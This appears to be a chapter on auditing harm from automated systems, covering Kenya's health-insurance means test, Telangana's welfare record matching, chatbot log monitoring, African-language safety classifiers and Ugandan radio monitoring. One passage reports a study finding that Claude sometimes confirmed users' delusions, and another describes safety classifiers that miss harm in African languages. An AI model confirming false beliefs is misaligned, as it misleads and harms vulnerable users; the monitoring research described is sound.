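1. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the authority for the exact formula, the variables and their weights, under Kenya's access-to-information law. The authority did not acknowledge the request.
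2. The journalists complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered the authority to respond.
3. In November 2025 the authority sent ten pages. They listed the 43 variables, gave the type of formula and named the data behind it, a 2021 government survey of 17,000 households. They did not include the weights.
4. The journalists got the survey from the national statistics bureau. It records what each household owns and consumes, so it contains both the traits that the test uses and the answer it is meant to predict.
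5. They divided the households into rural and urban ones, as the authority does, and estimated the missing weights from 80% of each group.
6. They then used the rebuilt formula to predict the consumption of the remaining 20%, and compared the predictions with what the survey had recorded.

Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

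The rebuilt formula overpredicted consumption for 80% of the poorest households and predicted it correctly for 16%. It underpredicted consumption for more than 60% of the richest households. It placed 39% of the households in the poorest 40% above that group, and it placed more than half of those in the poorest quarter too high.

Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) shows how this happens with an illustrative farming couple in Murang'a County who earn 11,000 shillings a month. Their iron roof lowers the estimate by 1,710 shillings, but their phone raises it by 2,970, their electricity by 2,139 and their radio by 1,234. From all their answers, the formula estimates their income at 18,500 shillings. At 2.75% of income, they would owe about 509 shillings a month instead of about 303.

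The formula works worst for poor people who have something in common with richer people. The formula was more likely to miss a poor household if it had electricity, if its head had finished secondary school, if most of its members were women or if it was in a prosperous county. One elderly farmer in the survey sometimes skipped meals for lack of food. Under the formula, the farmer's household would owe more than two and a half times the correct amount, partly because it had a radio and a covered toilet and the farmer had spent a year at a vocational school.

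### Why regression overestimates the poor

This can happen without a programming mistake. The test uses linear regression, which gives every trait a weight and adds up the results. Two families with the same roof, radio and schooling get the same prediction, even if one consumes three times as much as the other. At best, the prediction falls somewhere in between, which is too high for the poorer family and too low for the richer one. Families at the very bottom have hardly anyone below them to pull their predictions down, so those predictions are mostly too high.

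The size of the effect depends on R², the share of the differences between households that the formula explains. Lighthouse Reports found an R² of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones, in line with similar tests in other countries. In a regression like this one, the predictions are on average closer to the mean than the truth by roughly that factor:

average prediction ≈ mean + R² × (true value − mean)

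The Kenyan test predicts the logarithm of consumption, so the rule applies to ratios. Suppose a typical rural household consumes 8,000 shillings a month and a poor one consumes half as much, 4,000. The average prediction for these poor households is about 8,000 × 0.5^0.46, or 5,800 shillings, which is 45% too high. For households that consume twice the typical amount, 16,000 shillings, the average prediction is about 11,000, which is 31% too low.

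The minimum payment makes this worse. A household with an income below about 10,900 shillings should pay the minimum of 300 shillings, because 2.75% of its income is less than that. No mistake can lower its bill, so every error that changes the bill is an overcharge.

Officials could have shifted the errors towards the rich, but chose not to. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for a consultancy, explained in The Elephant's full investigation, *Hiding Behind AI* (2026), that a rich person whose bill is too low will never report it, whereas a poor person whose bill is too high can appeal. The government therefore gave priority to assessing the rich correctly and relied on poor people to report errors, although they are the least likely to complain.

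### What the consultants had warned

The journalists also obtained an unpublished report by IDinsight, a consultancy that reviewed the test shortly before it went into use. The report called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey behind the model included too few people from the poorest areas and was out of date after several economic shocks. IDinsight expected that, without new data, the test would get contributions wrong, above all for the poor. It recommended giving Kenyans a way to contest unfair results.

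At the end of September 2024, days before the launch, IDinsight delivered a revised version. It first sorted households into low, middle and high incomes, then estimated a narrower income band. It also added fixed rules, such as moving every household whose head was retired or out of work into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. The consultants estimated a 7% improvement for low-income households but did not guarantee it.

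When the journalists tested these changes on the 2021 survey, the share of households put in the right band fell from 54% with the original formula to 47%. This comparison may be unfair to IDinsight, which had gathered new data because it considered the old survey unreliable. The consultancy told the journalists that improving the model's overall performance was not part of its job. It isn't clear whether the authority adopted the changes, since its November 2025 reply described the original formula.

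A former UN employee confirmed that the UN had advised against using the test as it stood. In *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026), Maritim, Mbau and colleagues studied an earlier Kenyan scheme that subsidised insurance for the poor. The officials and partners they consulted worried that the new test would exclude poor people and could be manipulated.

### The appeal line and a broken leg

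Florence Atieno, who lives in Huruma, a poor part of Nairobi, struggled to pay her contribution while she was pregnant. She used the automated appeal line, which rejected her appeal without giving a reason, according to Lighthouse Reports. Without a reason, Atieno can't tell whether the authority rejected her facts or never looked at them, and her appeal gives other people no information they can use. One refusal also doesn't show how the line treats other people. Outsiders could judge that only if the authority published how many people appeal and how many succeed.

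We can apply the four questions to the case of Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living near Nairobi's main rubbish dump and broke a leg badly in a fall. According to The Elephant, the hospital told her she had to pay 7,800 shillings, a year's contributions at 650 a month, before the operation she urgently needed. Her friends raised less than half. The hospital sent her home, and she had the operation a week later.

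The system was certainly used, and the delay followed the bill, but it is unclear whether a different output would have changed what happened. At the minimum rate, a year would have cost 3,600 shillings. If her friends raised about half of the 7,800 shillings, or 3,900, their collection might just have covered it. But it isn't known exactly how much they raised, or whether her income was low enough for the minimum rate. The demand for a whole year's money in advance could also explain the delay, and that was a policy unrelated to the formula. The test is therefore a possible cause of her delay. The reconstruction provides much stronger evidence that it caused overcharging among poor Kenyans in general.

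### The authority's defence and the limits of the test

The authority did not answer the journalists' questions before publication, but defended the test two days afterwards. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that the test assessed 92% of informal households at 850 shillings a month or less, with 45% between 300 and 500 and 47% between 501 and 850. Only 0.4% had to pay more than 3,500.

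These figures show that most bills are fairly low, but not that they are correct. A household that should pay 300 shillings but is billed 650 is among the 92%. To test accuracy, the authority would have to compare the bills with what households actually earn or consume.

The authority has a better argument when it says the old system was unfair. According to People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026), it pointed out that someone earning 10,000 shillings used to pay 500, or 5%, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17%. Charging everyone 2.75% is fairer if the test estimates their income correctly. But if the test charges a household with 10,000 shillings 650, that household pays 6.5%, more than before, and can no longer opt out. The authority also said that large errors were unlikely because universities, research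 institutions and development partners had helped to design the test. IDinsight, one of the outside bodies it consulted, had predicted such errors.

Some press coverage overstated the findings. The People Daily article says the investigation found that 80–90% of people would pay too much, but the 80% figure applies only to the poorest households.

The reconstruction has limits, most of which Lighthouse Reports lists. The journalists didn't have the authority's weights, and the authority may have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions afterwards in ways it didn't disclose, so the exact percentages could be off. The journalists tested the formula on answers given to trained surveyors, but real applicants fill in a form themselves and may make mistakes or lie. The authority says it takes some values from government databases to prevent this. The journalists didn't compare the test with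 other ways of setting contributions, so they can't say whether another method would do better.

The direction of the error is much more certain than its size. The direction follows from how regression works, similar tests elsewhere err the same way, and people who helped design the Kenyan test expected it. An Australian government study of four countries, which Lighthouse Reports cites, found that such tests classed between 44% and 71% of poor households as not poor. The authority could settle the rest of the dispute by running the survey's 17,000 households through its real system and publishing the results.

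The test was still in use in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). By the end of March, the authority had 12.6 million main members from the informal sector and 4.2 million from the formal sector, but only 4.78 million people were actively contributing. If employers were paying for everyone in the formal sector, only about one informal member in twenty was paying. That doesn't prove the bills were too high, since people may also distrust the authority or see no need for insurance while they are well. In July the government had announced that it would drop a means-tested model for funding university students, and a senator urged the president to do the same with health insurance, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026).

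### Wrong matches in Telangana

Samagra Vedika, the welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana that Amnesty International tried to audit, makes a different kind of mistake when it matches records. It searches up to 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to the same person, and marks people as ineligible for subsidised food if it finds, for example, that the family owns a car. Names, addresses and birth dates are written differently in each database, so the system has to judge how similar two records are. Amnesty explains that such software usually discards the pairs that obviously don't match, scores the rest for similarity, and groups the records that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system confuse fewer strangers with each other but miss more people who own a car. Amnesty warns that a government which has paid for the system to save money has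 a reason to prefer confusing strangers over missing car owners.

Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. The state cancelled her family's food card in 2016 and rejected her application for a new one in 2021. The algorithm had mistaken her husband Syed Ali, who pulled a rickshaw, for a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. A local charity helped her trace the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials accepted this, but then wrongly said that the family's income was too high.

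Correcting the error didn't bring back her subsidised rice, because the officials only replaced one wrong reason with another. Under the state's procedure, they had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the system, while agreeing with it took no extra work. A reviewer who applied the drug rules mechanically would wrongly count her continued loss of rice in the system's favour.

The number of people the system wrongly excluded is harder to determine. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards without notice between 2014 and 2019, but it introduced Samagra Vedika to the food scheme only in 2016, as a pilot, so the system can't have caused all the cancellations. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to visit people and check the roughly 1.9 million cards cancelled since 2016. About 492,000 people applied for a check. By July the state had processed 205,734 of these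 applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

The share of wrongful cancellations among all cancelled cards could be lower or higher than the 7.5% that the investigation treats as a minimum. It would be lower if people who knew they had been wrongly cut off were more likely to apply, and it could be higher if the poorest never heard of the checks. The only firm minimum is 15,471 cards, about 0.8% of those cancelled. The state claimed that it attached a car or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, but that figure measures something else, and the state published no data that others could use to check it. It also said that its departments had verified the system on samples and found it very accurate.

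An outside test of the software would have helped, but nobody managed to carry one out. The state refused to release the code, saying the company that made it had rights over it. The law allows disclosure of trade secrets when the public interest is greater, and Amnesty found that officials hadn't considered this. Amnesty then planned to send invented records through a commercial version of the same product and see which ones it matched. It gave up after a year's work, largely because buying access cost too much. Amnesty notes that nearly all successful outside audits have been of software that the public agency built or owned.

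South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the state was using the same system to decide on new applications.

### What an audit can find without a complaint

The two cases needed different methods because the errors are different.

| | Kenya's health-insurance test | Telangana's Samagra Vedika |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | It estimates a poor household's income too high | It gives one person another person's car |
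| Who is affected | Mostly poor people who share traits with richer ones | People whose records resemble somebody else's |
| What outsiders obtained | The variables, the type of formula and the survey | Some documents, interviews and court records |
| How they found the error | They rebuilt the formula and tested it on a survey | They traced people who had complained or gone to court |
| Easiest to prove | The pattern across thousands of households | The mistake in one family's case |

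In Telangana, one car registration number was enough to prove that the system had identified the wrong man, but no household survey could have predicted his case because it depended on two people's names. In Kenya, a survey revealed the pattern, but somebody would have to add up everything a family consumes to prove that its bill is wrong.

The Kenyan reconstruction didn't rely on complaints, so it could count poor families who had never questioned their bills and rich families who paid too little and would never report it. The survey existed before the launch, so the authority could have run the same test in 2024, before anyone was harmed, and published the error rates for each income group.

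The Indian investigators depended much more on people who had already spoken up. For a related story in the state of Haryana, where a family database had marked living people as dead and stopped their pensions, journalists filed nearly a hundred information requests. Rebelo reports that they received hundreds of thousands of names of rejected people and couldn't visit them all, so they looked for names that also appeared in local news or court petitions. This was a sensible way to find cases they could prove, but it was least likely to find people who had told nobody. A random sample of 300 names from the same list would have taken more visits to find each wrongful case, but could have been used to estimate an error rate.

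An audit of a formula can't show what happened to people afterwards. The Kenyan reconstruction can't identify who received a wrong bill or show whether anyone stayed away from a clinic because of one. Grace, a volunteer who helps people in Nairobi register, told the journalists that people were dying at home because they couldn't pay. She may well be right, but to check this, someone would have to actively follow up with households with high and low bills.

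Where a formula has a cut-off, investigators can make a fairer comparison, between people just below it and people just above it. Suppose a cash programme accepts households that score below 50. A family that scores 49 and a family that scores 51 are almost equally poor, but only the first gets the money. If 7% of the families just below the line took a child out of school the following year, and 12% of those just above it did, not getting the money is the most likely reason for the difference. Investigators would need a few thousand families close to the line to be sure of a difference that size, and the operator's log to identify them.

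## Signals in system logs, public records and radio

People leave traces of harm without meaning to report anything. The lender's log shows that Akinyi was refused a loan. If she can no longer pay school fees and her daughter misses school, the register shows the absence. If she rings a radio phone-in about lenders, anyone with a receiver can record her. Investigators can search these traces even if she never complains or answers a call, but they can find only harm that leaves a trace somebody can recognise.

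### What chatbot providers look for

Companies that run chatbots usually store the conversations but have far too many for staff to read. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a tool described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The tool then groups similar summaries, discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and titles the rest. An analyst sees each group's title and size and can look into any that seem worrying. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

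In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this tool to look for harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In 0.076% of conversations, about 1 in 1,300, Claude did something that could severely distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having acted on a false belief.

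These rates are probably too low. The first model missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Users who regret following Claude's advice are counted only if they return to the same conversation and say so, and most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it. Ratings would have been a worse guide, because conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

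The main results are broken down by subject, not by country or language. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those on software. Tamkin and colleagues compared languages to learn what people talk about, and deliberately gave the tool no way to analyse conversations by place. They also left business customers out of their published results, and Sharma and colleagues studied only the consumer chatbot. If Juma's health app ran on Claude, neither study would have included Halima's case.

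Severe cases in rare languages are also hard to detect. If a language accounts for 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations, its 1,500 conversations would include about one severe case at the average rate, too few to estimate how common such cases are in that language. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information could be extracted from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. An analyst would need about 66,000 conversations in the language to expect 50 severe cases, and all 50 would have to be placed in the same group.

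Even counting conversations by language is difficult, because people mix languages when they chat. *Language Diversity* (2025) tested three language-identification tools on 994 posts from a Reddit forum about Rwanda. One tool classified 62.7% of the posts as the local language, while the other two classified about 2%. All three were nearly perfect on news articles, so a provider that tested its tool only on news would be badly misled about the tool's accuracy on chats.

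### Safety classifiers in African languages

Many providers also run safety classifiers, programs that label a message as harmful or harmless. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on this task in ten African languages. The test material was based on questions by 155 African professionals, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. Models turned these questions into rules for a chatbot and into conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated both into the African languages.

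The table shows some results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a classifier misses harm or raises false alarms.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (8B) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
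| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Keeping the rules in English helps most of the models and costs a provider nothing. When everything was translated, the models misjudged 24% of Swahili conversations, 42% of Luganda ones and 44% of those in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 test conversations and the Luganda figure from 74, because the researchers threw out many poor translations. Translation mistakes may still account for some of the remaining errors.

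Newer models do better. *AfriGuard*, published by Azime, Alabi and colleagues in October 2026, tested models on about 2,000 requests in each of ten African languages, which native speakers had checked. Nearly half of the specialised classifiers scored 53 or less, about the same as random guessing, since around half the requests were harmful. The leading commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds, although one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored about 15 points lower than in English. The gap therefore depends heavily on what an operator can afford. Cheap tools can improve too, since a small classifier that the researchers trained on African data performed nearly as well as models up to 30 times its size.

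Azime and colleagues also found that some models failed to help with harmful requests in African languages only because their answers were garbled or incomplete. Counting unhelpful answers in a log as refusals would make these models look safer than they are, and would miss that they would be just as useless to someone asking about a sick child.

Because real harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real cases. Suppose 100 of 100,000 Luganda messages are harmful, and a classifier catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read roughly 63 flagged messages to find each real case, and they would need to know Luganda. Social media companies have often operated without such reviewers. *AfriHate* (2025) describes places in the Global South with no moderation at all, and others where platforms removed posts because of keywords taken out of context.

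### Who is missing from the log

Logs record accounts and devices, which don't reliably correspond to individual people. If four family members share a phone, their questions look like those of one person with many problems. A provider that studies each conversation separately avoids this confusion but can't follow up on anyone.

A voice note adds another step because software must usually transcribe it before a classifier can check it. If the software mistranscribes "she is bleeding" as something harmless, the classifier won't flag it.

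System logs miss the most when people use an AI through an intermediary. Juma might ask about 40 pregnant women in a year, all from his own account. A tool that discards groups with too few accounts would count the 40 women as one user and drop them. Halima's seizure would not appear in the log either, unless Juma mentioned it to the app.

Decision logs are easier to search than conversations because every entry has the same fields. An analyst can compare refusal rates between groups of applicants, or before and after a new version. The small bias against people who share phones (57% approved compared with 60%) could not be seen at a village meeting. If the lender scores 10,000 people a month and a fifth of them share a phone, it would take a little over two months to log the 4,200 sharers needed to detect the bias.

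If clerks suddenly start overruling a system, something has probably changed. But a low number of overrides doesn't prove that the system is accurate, because agreeing with it may be less work, as it was in Telangana. A decision log also doesn't record that a refused trader closed her stall, or that her neighbour never applied because she expected a refusal.

### Comparing districts with public records

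These consequences are more likely to show up in the administrative records that schools, clinics and welfare offices keep for their own purposes. Rao and colleagues' definition of monitoring excludes such society-wide indicators, so an operator that follows it may never look at them.

The simplest signal is a sudden change after a system comes into use. In an invented example, district A starts using a formula to decide who gets food aid, and district B doesn't use it yet.

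| District | Families collecting food aid before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the new formula | 10,000 | 8,600 | −14% |
| B, without it | 8,000 | 7,600 | −5% |

Families in both districts may have stopped collecting aid because the harvest was good. If the number of families collecting aid in A had changed at the same rate as in B, 9,500 would still be collecting it, so 900 more are missing than expected. Without the comparison with B, an analyst might have blamed the formula for all 1,400 missing families.

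Three checks are needed before anyone blames it for the 900:

- Did the districts move together before? If their yearly changes usually differ by up to 2 percentage points, a gap of 9 is remarkable. If they often differ by 10, it isn't.
- Did anything else change in A? If the ministry began paying through mobile phones in the same month, families without phones may have dropped out for that reason.
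- Did the missing families qualify? The formula may have correctly removed people who were too well off. Investigators could visit a random 100 of the families that left A's list. If 30 still qualify, the formula probably has a serious fault, whereas if 2 do, it has mostly done its job.

The comparison can't detect small harms. If the formula wrongly cut off 1% of A's families, those 100 families would be too few to distinguish from the ordinary difference between the districts. The comparison also misses families who never enrolled, unless somebody checks the list against a census or survey.

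Other records can also mislead. Loan defaults may fall after a lender introduces a harsh model, because the lender now refuses people like Akinyi, and it will call this a success. A patient who misses an appointment for HIV tablets may have collected them at another clinic. Benefits may go unclaimed because the notice went to a borrowed phone, or because the journey costs more than the benefit is worth. School enrolment can drop on paper because a new database has removed duplicate names, and governments often introduce a new database and a new formula together.

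When a country launches a system everywhere at once, as Kenya did with its health-insurance test, it has no district without the system to use as a comparison. A ministry that can't launch everywhere in the same month could draw lots to decide which districts go first, which would give it a fair comparison at almost no cost.

### Listening to Ugandan talk radio

People also talk about their problems in public. Radio is the most common source of news in Africa. According to Afrobarometer's *How Africans get their news is changing*, 59% of people across 38 countries get news from it at least a few times a week. Its audience is slowly shrinking, but women, poorer people and rural residents have better access to radio than to other media.

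*Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda* (Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2017) describes a tool that UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data initiative, built to search Ugandan talk radio. Small computers with antennas recorded stations in Kampala and the northern city of Gulu. Software removed the music, transcribed the speech and searched the transcripts for keywords. For health, it searched for the Luganda words for "doctor" and "medicine", and ignored a phrase that literally means "eating life" but is used to mean having fun. Analysts then listened to the matching clips and translated the useful ones.

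The software recognised about 50% of words in Luganda and 60% in Acholi, the main language in Gulu. It did worst on phone-ins, where callers speak fast over poor lines. The search could still find discussions of a topic despite these errors, because people usually mention several of the topic's keywords. But analysts reviewed 80,166 matches and found that about 96% were irrelevant and nearly a quarter were adverts.

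The tool's best result came in August 2016, when it picked up talk of cholera in refugee settlements two days before the government announced an outbreak. One correct rumour is weak evidence, because the value of such warnings depends on how many are false. The tool also found complaints that doctors were stealing medicine for their private clinics, and a report that patients were told they would have been treated if they had not "voted badly". In the north, it found accounts of storms and ruined crops of a kind that official disaster records often miss. Reports from the central region were less useful, and only 36% gave a location.

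A search for malaria mostly failed because few people seemed to be discussing it and Luganda has no specific word for the disease, only one that means "fever". AI harms would be even harder to find because callers may not suspect that software was involved. Analysts would have to search for what happened to people instead of for the technology.

People who call radio stations are not typical of the population. Men call much more often than women, and older men more than young people. Some stations make callers pay for the call, and people avoid subjects that carry stigma or could bring retaliation. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis note that listeners' backgrounds are unknown, so analysts can't correct for these differences as they would in a survey.

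### Later radio projects

Progress on speech recognition was slow at first. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Humanitarian Applications in Somali* (2018) describes a version for Somalia built with only 1.57 hours of transcribed Somali speech, compared with 6 to 9 hours for each Ugandan language. For *Machine Learning Analysis of Radio Data to Uncover Community Perceptions* (2024), Nakatumba-Nabende, Mukiibi and colleagues recorded six Ugandan stations during the Ebola outbreak of late 2022. Their software recognized 70% of words correctly in a standard collection of Luganda recordings, but only 53% on the radio. It still caught nearly every mention of eleven Ebola-related words in a test on 7.5 hours of broadcasts.

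The bigger limitation was that the researchers found 255 government adverts about Ebola but only 80 contributions from callers, and men dominated the discussion. Merely counting mentions of Ebola would largely have measured the government's own campaign. The callers did raise concerns the ministry needed to know about, such as doubts about the vaccines and worries about another lockdown.

Other projects use similar tools to find false claims. Fact-checkers in Ghana monitor ten local stations with software from the British charity Full Fact. In two weeks, the software found 12 repeats of one false claim about students. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a continent-wide early-warning system that would search social media, messages and radio for deepfakes and disinformation. Such a system would find more of the public harms that already dominate the incident databases,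 but hardly any hidden scoring errors.

Language models could replace the keyword lists, since they can find people who say they lost a benefit without being told why, however they phrase it. *WavePulse* (2024) used them to analyse nearly half a million hours of American talk radio and predicts that the method will work worldwide with few changes. That seems optimistic for Luganda phone-ins if half the words in the transcripts are wrong, and recording stations that don't stream online still requires an antenna nearby. But the training material is growing. *Sunflower* (2025) transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows, using software tuned for ten local languages, to build a language model for Uganda.

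### Is this surveillance of poor people?

Critics can object that these methods are surveillance. Poor people already hand over details of their roofs, phones and debts to get help, and these methods would also search their questions and phone calls. They have little say in it, and the agencies that receive the results may be the ones they fear. A radio caller who says a doctor refused treatment over a vote is speaking in public, but probably doesn't expect the call to end up in a searchable archive.

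The objection is serious because the same tools serve other purposes. Webster, writing for the research company ORB International, describes using its radio-monitoring system to study how an anti-government narrative exploited anger over land evictions. A government could use such a system to learn why people are angry or to identify them. Anthropic changes its safeguards when its staff look for people who misuse Claude. They switch off the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few employees have access.

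Monitoring can also become an excuse not to ask people. UN Global Pulse's *Spotlight Initiative radio reveals Ugandans' true attitudes to domestic violence* presents the radio tool as a way to save the cost of door-to-door surveys. Replacing those surveys with radio monitoring would leave out the people it is supposed to help, because a woman whose husband beats her is unlikely to say so on air, and most callers are men.

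Operators already hold most of these records and use them for their own purposes, so a ban on searching them for harm would leave people's privacy just as exposed and protect them less from harm. Safeguards can reduce the privacy risk, but each one hides some harms.

| Safeguard | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Discard small groups of conversations | A fault that affects one village or a rare language |
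| Allow no analysis by place | A system that fails in only one district |
| Delete recordings that don't match the chosen topic | A harm that nobody thought to search for at the time |
| Publish only totals | The details someone would need to check a case or help the person |
| Let only the operator's staff see the data | Mistakes the operator has a reason to overlook |

Analysts can avoid some of these losses by pooling districts before they discard small groups. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong advice to 40 people in each of 30 districts. If an analyst splits the conversations by district and then discards groups under 50, nothing is left. Pooling the districts first gives a group of 1,200. But pooling can't reveal a fault that affects only 40 people in a single district, and Tamkin and colleagues count anything that could identify a village of 100 people as private. Finding such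 a fault would require letting someone independent see small groups in confidence.

The objection applies much less to decision logs and enrolment totals, which let investigators check what an operator did without reading what anyone said. It makes sense to search these first, and to turn to conversations or radio for harms that the other records can't show. Whoever holds recordings of callers should be separate from the police and the benefits office. It would be only fair for radio stations to tell callers that researchers are listening, but the callers with the most to fear may then hang up.

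## Estimating harm from few and uneven reports

A search of complaints, logs and broadcasts usually produces a small number, and somebody then has to decide what it means. Suppose Akinyi's lender scored 10,000 applicants last quarter and a helpline received 20 complaints about wrongful refusals. On average,

reports = people exposed × harm rate × reporting rate

The 20 complaints could mean that the lender wrongly refused 1 applicant in 50, harming 200 people, a tenth of whom complained. They could equally mean that it wrongly refused 1 in 500, harming only 20 people, all of whom complained. Waiting for more complaints would not show which is true, because we would expect 80 after a year in either case. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove the same for problems that residents report to a city. If analysts have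 only one report per problem, they can't separate how often problems occur from how readily people report them.

Collisions involving self-driving cars show that the number of reports can be only weakly related to the number of events. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these filings with the news-based AI Incident Database (AIID). From 2019 to early 2025, the companies reported collisions in every month, with up to 22 in a single month. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months and never more than four in a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The AIID also includes a few crashes outside California, but these can hardly explain such a weak correlation.

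To estimate harm, analysts need information beyond the number of complaints. They can use complaints about other systems, the make-up of the exposed population, repeat reports of the same problem, or a second list of cases.

### Comparing complaints across systems

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare reports about it with reports about other drugs, a method called disproportionality analysis. In an invented example, the helpline has 40 complaints about Akinyi's lender and 600 about other lenders.

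| | Refused after repaying every earlier loan | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinyi's lender | 12 (a) | 28 (b) | 40 |
| Other lenders | 30 (c) | 570 (d) | 600 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6

With so few complaints, the ratio is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 3.3 to 10.8. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the thresholds analysts use most often: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from chance. The lender's is about 34, so its refusals deserve a closer look.

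The method is attractive where few people complain because a general reluctance to complain cancels out. If half as many of the lender's customers had complained about each problem, 6 of the 20 complaints would be about refusals, which is still 30%. The method can fail when reluctance differs by problem. Customers may complain freely about a wrong fee but keep quiet about a refusal because they feel ashamed of it. If that is equally true at every lender, the ratio is unaffected, but if it is stronger at this one, the ratio comes out too low.

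Publicity distorts the ratio in the other direction. After a radio programme about this lender's refusals, more people will report them even if the lender refuses no more people than before. Drug-safety specialists call this notoriety bias. Duplicate reports also inflate the count, since one family that complains by phone, by WhatsApp and through a paralegal can reach the minimum of three reports alone.

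A surge of complaints about one problem can also hide another. Suppose the lender's app crashes for a weekend and 200 customers complain about it. The 12 refusals are now 12 of 240 complaints, or 5%, and the ratio falls to 1 even though nothing about the lender's refusals has changed. Analysts can check for this by removing the complaints about the crash and recalculating the ratio. But removing complaints wouldn't expose a lender that harmed its customers ten times as often as its competitors in every way, because it would have the same mix of complaints as they do and a ratio of 1. The ratio would also be 1 if all the lenders had bought the same faulty scoring model.

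A PRR of 6 therefore doesn't mean that the lender's customers are six times as likely to suffer a wrongful refusal. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that many published drug studies make this kind of mistake, and that a missing signal doesn't prove safety. They recommend using the method as a first screen and then reading the individual reports. Here that would mean reading 12 complaints, which would take an afternoon and might reveal the borrowed phones.

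The method works best for events that are rare and often caused by drugs. Health records are a better source for heart attacks, because those have so many other causes. For the same reason, the method works better for complaints that the state has given somebody a stranger's car than for complaints that a business has failed.

### Testing which groups are over-represented

Disproportionality analysis can pick out the lender, but not the customers it harms most. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) look for the groups harmed most, using only complaints about a single system. They compare a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone the system affected. If people who share a phone make up 20% of applicants and 35% of complainants, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. The lender or a regulator has to supply the group's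 share of applicants.

Over-representation mixes harm with willingness to report:

share of reports ÷ share of population = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm, or RR, is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average. Analysts can't observe either, but they may be willing to assume that no group's relative reporting exceeds some limit b. If a group is over-represented by at least β, it follows that

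RR ≥ β / b

Suppose no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. If a group sends 1.75 times the average number of reports per person, it then suffers at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average harm per person.

Complaints arrive one at a time, and a helpline would like to check the data after each one. An ordinary statistical test gives too many false alarms if repeated hundreds of times, so Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which allow constant checking. One version works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with one imaginary shilling and bets part of the balance on each new complaint coming from that group. The odds are set so that the bets make no profit on average unless the group is over-represented by more than β, so a large profit is good evidence that it is. With 29 groups and a 10% overall risk of a false alarm, the analyst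 raises the alarm when the balance for any group reaches 290 shillings.

Dai and colleagues replayed American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Other versions of the test needed 34 to 69 reports for the men. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. But to run the test on those reports, someone would already have had to suspect myocarditis. The researchers also had to combine separate figures for age and sex to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated.

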